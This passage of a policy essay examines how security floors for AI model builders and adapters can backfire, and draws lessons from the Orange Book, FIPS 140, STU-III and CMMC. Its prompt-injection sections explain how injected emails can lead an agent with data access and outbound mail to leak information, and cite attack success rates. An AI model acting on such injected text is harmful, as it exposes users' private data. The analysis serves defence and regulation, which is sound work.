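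Laufer and colleagues' example falls in the corresponding range. With r = 1, safety is 0.50 without regulation and falls to 0.49 under a floor of 0.49 that applies only to the adapter. The builder then gets 88% of the revenue, and the adapter makes no profit. In simulations, they also found backfiring under other standard bargaining rules.

The researchers then let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. When only the adapter had a safety floor, the builder put all its effort into performance and left safety to the adapter. In another simulation with one builder and three adapters in different fields, an adapter-only floor lowered safety in two of the three fields. The results could differ because the adapters have different costs and revenues. The same researchers' earlier model without regulation, in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), distinguished three kinds of firm: contributors,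 which improve the general model; free-riders, which sell it as it is; and abstainers, which stay out.

Tsoy's later model, which never produces backfiring, makes different assumptions about how adapters behave and how builders get paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an adapter with no floor to meet adds the same amount of safety regardless of what the builder does. Tsoy's adapters bring the product up to a fixed total, so they already do more when the builder does less, and a weak floor gives the builder no new opportunity to shift work onto them. Tsoy's builder also invests before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a model that saves its customers safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms settle the split first, so the builder gets nothing for saving the adapter work.

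AI developers usually set prices after training their models, which is closer to the order of events in Tsoy's model, so backfiring is probably a special case. But in Tsoy's model, a rule that binds only the builder can still fail to raise total safety. Suppose adapters aim for a total of 10 units of safety, and the builder contributes 4, so the adapters add 6. If a rule raises the builder's contribution to 7, the adapters cut theirs to 3 and the total is still 10. The two models differ on which one-sided rule is more likely to fail, but both suggest that a regulator should check the finished product as well as the underlying AI model.

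### From safety to resistance against attackers

Laufer and colleagues' model is about safety in general, and several of its assumptions fit poorly when the danger is a deliberate attack.

Customers in the model pay for every unit of safety. If they can't see how well an email agent resists attack, they won't pay for hardening. Without regulation, firms then do no hardening, and by the lemma no floor can backfire. So the warning about weak standards applies least in markets where hidden quality makes standards most useful. But binding both firms no longer benefits them. Both gained because customers paid for the extra safety, and without that payment the floors only add to their costs.

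The adapter also has to know how much hardening the builder has done. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. If the builder in the example secretly stopped investing, the adapter would add its usual 1 unit, the product would miss the floor of 1.6, and the builder would earn 2 instead of 3. The builder therefore has no reason to stop in secret, provided that customers notice the worse product and pay less for it. If customers don't notice either, the builder can neglect hardening with or without a standard.

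A single number is also a poor measure of a model's resistance to attack, because the same model can be much easier to attack in one product than in another. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, the blogger manveerc reports figures that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model in February 2026. When the model was operating a computer with every safeguard on, automated attacks took it over 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts. In coding environments the rate was zero. A builder's test score is therefore of limited use to an adapter unless the test resembles the adapter's product. Testing each part separately isn't enough either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations look at models or finished applications but miss the components in between and how they interact.

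In the model, the adapter can only add safety, but a real adapter can also undo the builder's work. For example, it might give the email agent access to every inbox in the firm and let it email anyone, which would make a successful attack much more damaging.

The model also assumes that penalties are always severe enough to make firms comply. In practice, an adapter might ignore a floor and risk a fine. Under the adapter-only floor of 2.4, it earns 1.42 by ignoring the floor and nothing by meeting it, so it will comply only if it expects to pay more than 1.42 in fines. When the builder has to supply 1.2, the adapter gains only 0.04 by ignoring its floor, so a small fine is enough. The builder then has a stronger incentive to break the rules than the adapter does, because it could earn as much as 4.76 by ignoring its own floor while the adapter still met the adapter's floor. But a few builders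 supply many adapters, so a regulator with limited staff would probably still prefer to police the builders.

Finally, the model includes no attackers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI erodes the defender's, so the more the defender spends, the more the attacker gains from investing. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker also responds to the defender, observing its investment before choosing how hard to search for a weakness. Neither model implies that defence is futile, but a product that meets a floor of 2.4 on the day of the test may be well below it a year later, even if neither firm has changed anything. A floor on resistance to attack therefore needs regular retesting with new attacks, and someone has to pay for the repairs.

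The threat of attack also strengthens the case for binding the firm that builds a general model. An attack that works on the model may work on many of the products that use it, so an attacker needs less effort per victim. Each firm that adapts the model has little reason to prevent losses beyond its own product.

### Who should do what about prompt injection?

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes how model developers and deployers divide security work in practice. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions over text from strangers, while deployers, the organisations that use the agent, are responsible for sandboxing, access limits and monitoring.

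The Forum also uses an email agent as an example. A stranger can steal mail through the agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A deployer could therefore stop the attack by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or send mail only to approved addresses. These limits work however cleverly the attacker words the message, because they operate outside the model. They also make the agent less useful, especially to a firm whose new customers write from unfamiliar addresses.

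Suppose a standard allows no more than 1 in 100 injected emails to cause a leak. If the model obeys 4 in 100 and the deployer's safeguards stop three quarters of the resulting leaks, the agent just passes. If the builder does less and the model obeys 20 in 100, the safeguards must stop 95% of the leaks. The deployer might manage this by having staff approve nearly every outgoing message, but then the agent would save them little time. This arithmetic assumes the safeguards are as likely to work against the injections that fool the model as against any others. A capable attacker will look for messages that get past both the model and the safeguards, so the true leak rate would probably be higher.

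Amazon sells access to AI models through AWS's Bedrock service, whose documentation page *Prompt injection security* states that the responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". This resembles a floor that binds only the adapter. AWS compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, and which application developers are expected to prevent. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because databases give developers a reliable way to keep commands separate from data and language models don't. A customer can limit the damage when a model treats data as commands, but can't retrain a model it only rents. AWS does offer its customers filters against prompt injection, so unlike the builder in the example, it hasn't stopped investing.

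The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides the work more evenly. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, and had reviewers from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. In one example, a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The framework holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider must isolate customers from one another, and the application developer must filter inputs and control access to data. The organisation using the chatbot must decide which data the chatbot may access and have a plan for incidents. Without such a division, according to CoSAI, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

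The framework leaves penalties to contracts and regulators, so it determines who is at fault but gives no one a new reason to invest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the economics of accident law to explain why this matters: if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rules don't expose to the loss has a reason to underinvest. Laufer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but this argument doesn't depend on their particular cost formulas.

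Another reason to divide the duties is that builders and users know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users best understand what they will do with a system but may not know about weaknesses that arose before it reached them. For example, a builder can't know which inboxes a customer will open to an agent, and the customer can't know which attacks the builder left out of training. European law already divides some duties this way. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its provider.

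Two minimum requirements would be sensible for the email agent. The first would limit how often the model obeys injected instructions in a standard set-up, and the second would limit how often the finished agent leaks data with its real permissions. The second matters more to the buyer. The first keeps the model's builder from leaving all the work to its customers, so that each firm adapting the model doesn't have to discover its weaknesses for itself.

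A government buyer may struggle to bind the builder directly, because it often contracts with the adapter. It can still require adapters to use a model that has passed the test for builders. A builder that fails would then lose the government business of all its adapters, a much larger loss than any one contract. If the builder doesn't care about losing that business, and no other model will do, the buyer can only raise the minimum standard for adapters. The example suggests that this can still produce a hardened product, but the adapters would earn little or nothing from it, and those with higher costs would leave.

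## What happened when the US government demanded rated operating systems?

The closest precedent for a demanding AI security standard is the scheme the US government used to rate operating systems from 1983 until the late 1990s. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls what each may do. The government wanted commercial products that could keep military secrets from a determined attacker, but vendors mostly supplied products with passwords, access controls and logs.

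### The Orange Book

In the early days of computing, the armed forces could protect a computer by locking it in a vault. This stopped working in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly moved ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally flew classified missions. It wanted staff without security clearances to use the same mainframe that processed classified information. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), a Pentagon task force reported in 1970 that existing technology could not make this safe. In 1972, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a second panel found that teams trying to break through existing systems' security controls had succeeded every time.

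At first the government paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed for the government to instead publish security criteria and evaluate the products that computer makers sold to everybody. He wanted industry to build in security "as part of their normal product, which they'd make available to anyone". So he hoped from the start that improvements would spread to other customers, which is the last step in the argument for high standards. The official aims were narrower. The first one that Chokhani (1992) lists is a wide choice of commercial products for the government's own use.

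The criteria came out in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. They sorted products into seven classes, each of which included the requirements of the class below it.

| Class | What it required, roughly |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing. This was for products that failed to reach a higher class. |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who sees their files. |
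| C2 | The system also logs what each person does and clears leftover data before another user can read it. |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "Secret", and the system enforces rules based on them. |
| B2 | The rules cover the whole system, which has a clear security design and limits hidden channels for leaking data. |
| B3 | The code that enforces security is separate from the rest and simple enough to analyse thoroughly. |
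| A1 | A mathematical proof shows that the design obeys the security rules. |

The biggest change comes between C2 and B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. A malicious program that the owner runs by mistake has the same power, so it can give the file to anyone. From B1 upwards, mandatory controls block Secret data from being copied to a place where someone without clearance could read it, even if the owner or the program tries to copy it there. A firm that blocks its email agent from sending confidential files outside is using the same idea.

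The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), carried out the evaluations without charging a fee, though vendors had to spend a good deal of time and money supplying information. Products that earned a rating went on a public list, which vendors could quote in advertisements and government buyers could use in their specifications. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls an argument among the people writing the requirements over whether to let vendors choose their own mix. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, won it by pointing out that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but can't judge which of two technical designs is better, so they needed a short, ranked list of grades.

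The lowest class in each division was also meant to be achievable by a vendor that had reached the top of the division below. The Center expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really needed. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels".

### Few vendors climbed the ladder

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had a rating of B2 or above. One was Multics, which MIT and its industrial partners had designed with security as a goal. Its manufacturer was about to discontinue it. The other was Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it.

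MacKenzie and Pottinger report that when Honeywell planned a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most about 5 percent more customers than a B3 rating, so the company dropped the proofs that A1 required. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then stopped marketing it and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a security consultancy. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, counted evaluations under the Orange Book and its successors from 1984 to 2006 and found that few products ever changed their assurance level.

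The best-known casualty was a security kernel that Digital Equipment built for its VAX computers. Paul Karger and others who worked on the kernel described it in a 1991 retrospective. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each simulated computer could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep their existing programs. The kernel controlled what passed between the simulated computers, so if one held Secret data and another held unclassified data, a malicious program in the first could not simply copy Secret files to the second.

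Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing with outside customers began only in late 1989. Those tests went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 anyway. By then, the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Customers were also moving from shared machines to individual workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have reduced Digital's sales even in close NATO allies.

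The manager who cancelled the kernel was Steven Lipner, who also wrote the 2015 history. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was a better business decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. SCOMP's sales suggest that Lipner was right, though he has an obvious interest in blaming the market.

High assurance was also very expensive. Smith worked on LOCK, a secure system sponsored by the NSA and built to A1 requirements. Its security core took 211,000 hours of labour, about a year's work for a hundred people. The developers finished their proofs and shipped a product, but never completed the evaluation. The NSA used the product anyway, which was reasonable because it had seen the evidence itself, but this meant that the agency that ran the ratings had in effect waived the need for one.

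### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s the Center was concentrating on the lower ratings. Its new slogan, "C2 by '92", referred to the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), a directive from the government's National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee. The directive gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to put C2 protection on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information, if the users had different levels of access.

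Completed evaluations rose from 4 in 1990 to a peak of 17 in 1994, then fell to 3 by 1998. Lipner takes these figures as a sign that the initiative worked. The National Academies committee wrote in 1991 that many people believed the directive had stimulated production of C2 systems.

Lipner's figures look less favourable to the directive when divided by class.

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
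|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 or A1 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 20 | 56 |

The directive called for C2, but most of the growth in evaluations was in B1. C2 evaluations rose only from about 1.7 a year to 2.5. In 1994, vendors completed 6 evaluations at C2, 7 at B1 and 4 at higher levels. The directive may have encouraged the higher ratings indirectly, by persuading vendors that the government was serious. But the 1991 committee had already noticed a trend towards B1, which vendors often reached by adapting existing products.

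The totals also overstate the number of secure products. They include databases and network components as well as operating systems, and Lipner notes that repeated evaluations of the same products inflate the B1 figures in particular. Among the highest ratings, several of the later evaluations were of new versions of SCOMP, and two more were of the version of Xenix that IBM gave away. Lipner says nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or above.

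The directive was also weaker than its slogan suggested. It required C2 protection but did not require agencies to buy a product with a C2 rating. Agencies could grant themselves exceptions if compliance was too expensive, technically unsound or likely to delay their work, as long as they wrote down the reasons. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISS)* (1988) set the same deadline for military systems and allowed similar exceptions. For systems that needed more than C2, it explicitly let buyers use unlisted products with suitable features.

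Lipner's explanation of how the policy worked doesn't depend much on enforcement. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so it became hard for agencies to buy an unevaluated one, and they ended up with rated products more or less by default. The directive is a plausible reason that vendors applied for evaluation. Evaluations took years, so the late peak is no evidence against it. But nobody has shown what vendors would have done without the directive.

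By the mid-1990s, some vendors valued a C2 rating enough to compete over it. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* announced that Windows NT 3.5 had joined the list in June 1995, and claimed an advantage over Novell, a rival maker of network software. Lee (1996), in *Novell's Approach To Red Book Evaluation*, replied for Novell that the rating covered Windows NT only as a standalone machine, so a customer who connected it to a network no longer had the evaluated system. Microsoft acknowledged that the networking functions were still being evaluated. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, in the summer of 1996 the rating also applied only if the floppy drive was disabled. A customer who bought Windows NT for an office network would therefore have learned little from the rating about how safe the network was.

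### Why agencies didn't buy what they had asked for

The National Academies committee collected 30 federal requests for tenders from 1989, two years after the directive. Five had no security requirement. Thirteen referred to government security standards, but three of those, all from the Pentagon, omitted the Orange Book level. Only six asked for auditing, one of the main features of C2. The sample was small, and some of the requests may have been for computers that the directive didn't cover. Still, vendors reading them would have had little reason to think that security decided who won the contracts.

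Agencies often dropped the rating requirements they had put in tenders. Vendors could object that a strict requirement limited competition, and the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. According to Schaefer, the Air Force wanted to specify B2 or equivalent for a purchase after Multics got its B2 rating, but the procurement officer refused because only Multics could qualify in time, which would make the requirement anticompetitive.

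These cases show how hard it was to reward the first vendor to reach a new level. Buyers dropped requirements that no product met, and they might not be allowed to impose a requirement that only one product met. A vendor that invested early might therefore win no business from the investment until a competitor caught up. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use purchasing rules to push suppliers past what they can already do.

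Some buyers asked for too much. Schaefer recalls many contracts that specified A1 where B1 would have been enough, and at least one that demanded A2, a class that had been dropped because it was beyond the state of the art. The Center urged customers to accept lower ratings. A developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that tenders would imply strong security requirements "and then they would be waived, watered down". Vendors who relied on the original wording would have overestimated the market for highly rated systems.

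Ratings also often arrived after newer technology had replaced the products they covered. A vendor typically took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation tended to come near the end. One member of the Center's staff told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Sybase spent five years developing a database to meet B1 and released it in February 1990, before the Center had finished its criteria for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to have used the database for a full year before any evaluation results appeared.

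Much of the delay came from arguments about what the Orange Book meant. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and thought the wording was clear, but the evaluators were often recent graduates who had never built an operating system. They treated each ruling on an unclear phrase as a precedent, and a ruling could take from weeks to years. Schaefer says these rulings always seemed to add requirements, a process that became known as "criteria creep". Vendors could not be sure of the requirements until they had finished their systems.

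Even RACF, IBM's security software for mainframes, which had been used as an example to explain C2, was rated only C1. Lipner recalls that it didn't clear leftover data from deleted files, because IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the machine down too much. Schaefer says the problem was that customers could switch off the audit log, again to improve performance. A competing product, ACF2, got a C2 at about the same time. Yet RACF was still among the leading products in its market in 1990, so the lower rating evidently did it little harm.

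Paperwork also grew. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s the evaluators were demanding much more, saying they couldn't understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators, and according to Lipner the vendors' own developers didn't use them. Critics of demanding standards predict this kind of response, but here the vendors were giving the evaluators what they asked for, not trying to avoid making a product more secure.

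MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle. Developing and evaluating a secure system made it expensive and out of date, so buyers chose cheaper, newer products. The small market then made each secure system even more expensive. Since missing ratings did not detectably hurt sales, a vendor could avoid these problems by not applying for a rating.

Many customers also disliked the mandatory controls. Banks worried more about people altering records than about people reading them, and had no use for a system built around military clearances. In an experiment with a military message system, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the standard security model was almost unusable for email that mixed several levels of classification. Schaefer couldn't persuade the Center's director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the Center's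 own list.

### Did the scheme fail?

Lipner says that if the aim was a rich supply of high-assurance systems, it is hard to see the result as "anything but failure". In 2014 an updated version of SCOMP was the only such system still on sale. He makes a stronger case that the effort succeeded in raising the minimum standard. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the controls that C2 required are common today.

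Lipner calls it an open question whether the scheme deserves the credit for those controls. In 1980 most commercial systems had no security features, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. Many people in the field attributed this change to government policy. But vendors had developed security software for IBM mainframes in the 1970s and early 1980s, as more customers began to share machines, and some of that work came before the Orange Book. The scheme probably sped up work on features that vendors already had some commercial reason to add. It did little for A1 systems, where the government would have had to supply nearly all the demand.

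Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products and because neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it wanted. He also faults the scheme for leading researchers into unproductive work. Schaefer still defends the small set of ordered classes and puts more of the blame on evaluation, whose unpredictable cost and length drove vendors away. If he is right, a faster process might have saved the scheme, though probably not its highest class, since SCOMP got its A1 rating within about the first two years and still found fewer than 30 buyers.

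### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American products, so other governments set up their own schemes, and a vendor selling in both the United States and Europe might need two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. When Lipner wrote his history, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results.

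The Common Criteria produced far more certificates than the Orange Book, though it covered many more kinds of product, including smart cards. Smith found between 200 and 300 evaluations a year from 2007 onwards, compared with 17 in the Orange Book's best year. The fourth of the seven assurance levels was by far the most common, and Smith says some people consider it barely tolerable. According to a 2006 government report, an evaluation at that level cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months.

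Most products still weren't evaluated. Smith checked products reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004 and estimated that only 3% to 6% had been evaluated, although the share was nearer 20% for firewalls. Many vendors got one certificate and never sought another. Others built up a staff to handle evaluations, trained their marketers to use the certificates, and continued to have products evaluated. Evaluation seems to have suited firms that could spread the overhead over many products.

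The certificates also don't seem to have identified products that were harder to attack. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He gives no figures, and the comparison may be unfair if the evaluated products were also the popular ones that researchers examined most closely. We can also learn little from it about A1 systems, since there were hardly any. Schaefer maintains that a design at B2 or above can defeat large classes of attack that would get through a C2 system. But most vendors had stopped below B2, and according to Smith, evaluators mainly checked whether a C2 product had certain features and gave little attention to how well they were built.

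The governments behind the Common Criteria came to agree with the critics. From about 2005 some of them questioned whether the process worked, and they eventually decided that examining products and their design documents in detail brought no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It would instead test whether particular features worked as specified. Such tests can detect a broken access control but can't show whether an attacker could bypass one that works.

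## How did suppliers respond to other purchasing rules?

Agencies weakened the Orange Book by buying products that had no rating. The US government had more success getting vendors to correct faulty encryption and making secure telephones affordable. It has struggled for almost ten years to get defence contractors to protect their networks. The best evidence that a purchasing rule can influence private buyers comes from green buildings in California, where nobody was trying to defeat the standard.

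### Encryption modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages the secret keys. It may be a chip, a smart card or a piece of software, and hundreds of products may contain the same one. US federal agencies must use modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. Government-accredited commercial laboratories test the modules that vendors submit, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency review the results before issuing a certificate.

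According to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*, the programme's director told a conference in 2002 that the laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules. These flaws involved physical security, key management or random number generation. Such flaws can make good encryption useless. For example, an attacker who can predict a module's random numbers can work out its keys. The laboratories also found security flaws in 88 of the 332 implementations of encryption algorithms they checked.

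By about 2011, the share of flawed modules had reached 61%, according to the NIST handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. Vendors corrected the flaws during testing. These corrections are direct evidence of hardening, which the Orange Book's history mostly lacks. A vendor whose module failed could find out what was wrong, repair it and still make the sale, so failing didn't waste the money it had already spent.

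NIST concludes that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that vendors would have sold the modules without finding the flaws themselves. Some vendors may have tested less because they knew a laboratory would check their modules, in which case some of the flaws reached the laboratory only because the programme existed.

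The figures also don't show that vendors learned to build better modules. The share of modules that arrived with flaws rose from 49% to 61%, rather than falling. This may be because many of the later vendors were new to the process and a revised version of the standard had replaced the original. The number of companies with validated products grew from 60 to more than 350. But the case for the programme depends on the repairs, and neither set of figures shows how many flaws the laboratories missed or whether attackers found validated modules harder to break.

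Cryptography is also unusually easy to test. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given input and key, so a laboratory can compare a module's output with the right answer. Laboratories have no equivalent list of right answers for every hostile message that an email agent might receive. A repaired random number generator will also normally stay repaired, whereas an agent that has learned to ignore one malicious email may obey a reworded version.

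The programme's main problem now is speed. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025) say in a September 2025 status report, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, that much of the process is manual and that it often takes too long for the industry. In a fuller draft under the same title, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) say that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. Delay can make buyers less secure, because an agency may have to choose between a certified old module and a new version that fixes a known flaw but is still awaiting certification.

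NIST is working with laboratories and companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft to automate parts of the review. Laboratories would submit test evidence in a standard format, and software would immediately flag inconsistencies that human reviewers now have to find. The team has built a demonstration server and sorted the required evidence into types that software can process and types that a person must still review. The work started with software modules and was still at the demonstration stage in April 2026.

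The project would also let organisations test their own products if they earned the same kind of accreditation as a laboratory. This would be quicker, but the tester would have a stronger interest in a pass. The risk of bias is smaller for tests with a single right answer, which NIST can check from the submitted evidence, than for tests that depend on how hard the tester tried to break the product.

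### The STU-III secure telephone

In the 1980s the NSA sponsored the STU-III, a telephone that encrypted conversations and data. The agency involved vendors in the design rather than publishing a standard and waiting for them to meet it. Five firms competed to produce designs, and three built products. The 1991 National Academies committee reported that less than three years passed between the award of the contracts and a commercial product, although years of research had come first. The price of secure communication fell from over $10,000 per unit to about $2,000.

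A firm making secure telephones would normally face two commercial problems. Customers can't tell good encryption from bad, and a secure telephone is no use unless the person at the other end has one too. The NSA had the expertise to judge the designs itself, which solved the first problem. To help with the second, the Pentagon bought several thousand telephones in 1990 and planned to lend most of them to defence contractors.

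Each telephone the Pentagon lent out made everyone else's more useful. Ten telephones allow secure calls between 45 pairs of users, while 1,000 allow them between 499,500 pairs. At $2,000 each, 5,000 telephones would have cost about $10 million, which is not much for a defence department to spend on starting such a network.

The committee credited the project with the fall in price, and it probably deserves much of the credit, since it produced the competing products. But the committee had no estimate of what the price would have been without the project. Electronics were getting cheaper anyway, and nobody has separated that trend from the effects of competition and large orders. The lower price is also not evidence of how well the telephones resisted attack. The case shows that a government can make a secure product affordable if it knows what it wants and accepts some of the development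 risk.

A government could run a similar competition for email agents by paying several firms to develop defences against prompt injection. This would reduce the cost of hardening, which is fixed in the earlier model. The government wouldn't need to give the agents away, because a hardened agent protects its owner even if nobody else has one. But the NSA already understood encryption well when it sponsored the STU-III, whereas no government agency knows as much about making a language model ignore instructions from strangers. A competition might therefore produce cheaper agents that are still easy to hijack. The NSA also transferred technology directly only to companies with majority US ownership. If a government did the same with AI defences, foreign suppliers and their customers would benefit less.

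### Security rules for defence contractors

Since 2017, contractors that handle the Pentagon's sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow security controls published by NIST. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a study for CSET, reports that contractors at first only had to attest that they met the requirements, and that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found they had failed to implement many of the controls, including some of the most basic.

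Nine contractors are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but later checks also found problems. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that audits of 117 suppliers had found hundreds of unmet requirements. The suppliers may still have met most of their requirements, since NIST's list has 110 for each supplier, or nearly 13,000 in total.

A survey of 300 defence suppliers in the same year found worse results. Schoemaker reports that 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. If every supplier that met the requirements also claimed to comply, then 57% of all the suppliers surveyed claimed compliance falsely, which is about 66% of those that fell short.

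In the terms of the earlier model, self-attestation therefore had a discriminating power of at most 0.34. A firm with $50 million at stake would gain about $17 million from meeting the standard honestly, less than the $20 million that hardening cost in that example. Real costs and contracts vary widely, but this shortfall helps explain why many firms signed the form and put off the work.

The calculation's main omission is the risk of getting caught. The Justice Department's 2025 settlements with contractors that broke their security promises give firms an incentive to be honest, but the strength of that incentive depends on how often the government catches firms that lie. Suppose compliance costs $500,000 and a settlement costs $5 million. A firm that cares only about money will lie unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 10%. The settlements prove the chance isn't zero, but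 they don't show whether it is nearer 1% or 50%.

#### The move to outside assessment

The Pentagon responded to the poor results with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It set up the programme in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. Under the original plan, most suppliers would have needed an on-site assessment by an outside organisation before they could win a contract.

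Suppliers and government agencies both objected. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would take over the government's job of deciding who was qualified to bid. After receiving 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit by 65%, from 221,286 to 78,085.

According to Schoemaker, the Pentagon estimates that self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, while outside assessment and certification would cost about $37,000. The $22,700 difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year across the roughly 80,000 companies affected. These figures cover only the cost of proving compliance, not the controls themselves, which companies must also pay for.

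The burden is much heavier for small suppliers. For a firm that makes a profit of $50,000 a year from Pentagon work, certification would cost 74% of that profit and self-assessment would cost 29%. For a firm that makes $5 million, certification would cost less than 1%. So a small firm might have good reason to give up defence work even if its security is excellent.

The Pentagon also did its part badly. Contractors need to know which information is sensitive in order to protect it. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials were sending out documents without the right markings and were not consistently checking contractors' networks. The Pentagon did not introduce instructions and annual training for its staff until 2020, at least three years after contractors had to comply. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors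 still described inconsistent marking as a major difficulty in 2026.

Outside audits have caused less trouble under FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. Schoemaker says this is because there are fewer audits and because the government, not the auditor, makes the final decision. FedRAMP assesses a particular service, whereas CMMC assesses a company's own systems and practices. Most AI systems will probably reach the government as products or services, so FedRAMP may be the better model for auditing them.

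#### CMMC in late 2026

Outside assessment is still not a general requirement. It was due to become one on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War (2026), suspended the plan on 13 July. Contractors must still assess themselves, and government assessors will check some of them.

The suspension was partly due to a shortage of assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported in May that there were only around 100 outside assessors, while experts thought the programme needed thousands. With 78,085 suppliers to certify, each assessor would have had about 780. The Pentagon had also made it risky to train as an assessor. It had already revised the programme once, and anyone who invested in becoming an assessor for November 2026 lost much of the expected work four months before it was due to begin.

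The other official reason was that firms were leaving. According to MeriTalk, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that costs, delays and the shortage of assessors were "actively forcing" new entrants and small businesses to opt out of contracts. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested many businesses would leave, and that small businesses would have to pay more than $7 billion to comply. An official account, Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, cites reports from the Small Business Administration on the costs.

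None of these accounts gives the number of firms that have left. A forecast made before the rule took effect can't supply one, and Davies was defending a decision to suspend the rule. Small firms may well be leaving, given the costs, but the public evidence is too weak to show how many or which ones.

The Pentagon then asked contractors for their views. Harper reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, and that Davies said more than half supported the suspension. That isn't surprising, since many of the respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and about uncertainty over what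 they had to protect. Only some mentioned the cost of outside assessors.

Many of these costs come from the security controls, which contractors have had to implement since 2017 whether or not anyone checked. Outside assessment makes the controls harder to skip. If a firm leaves because it would have to install controls it had claimed to have, the rule has worked as a minimum standard should. But if a firm with good security leaves because it can't afford the assessment, that is a loss. A count of departures wouldn't distinguish these two kinds of firm, so the government would also need to know how secure the departing firms were.

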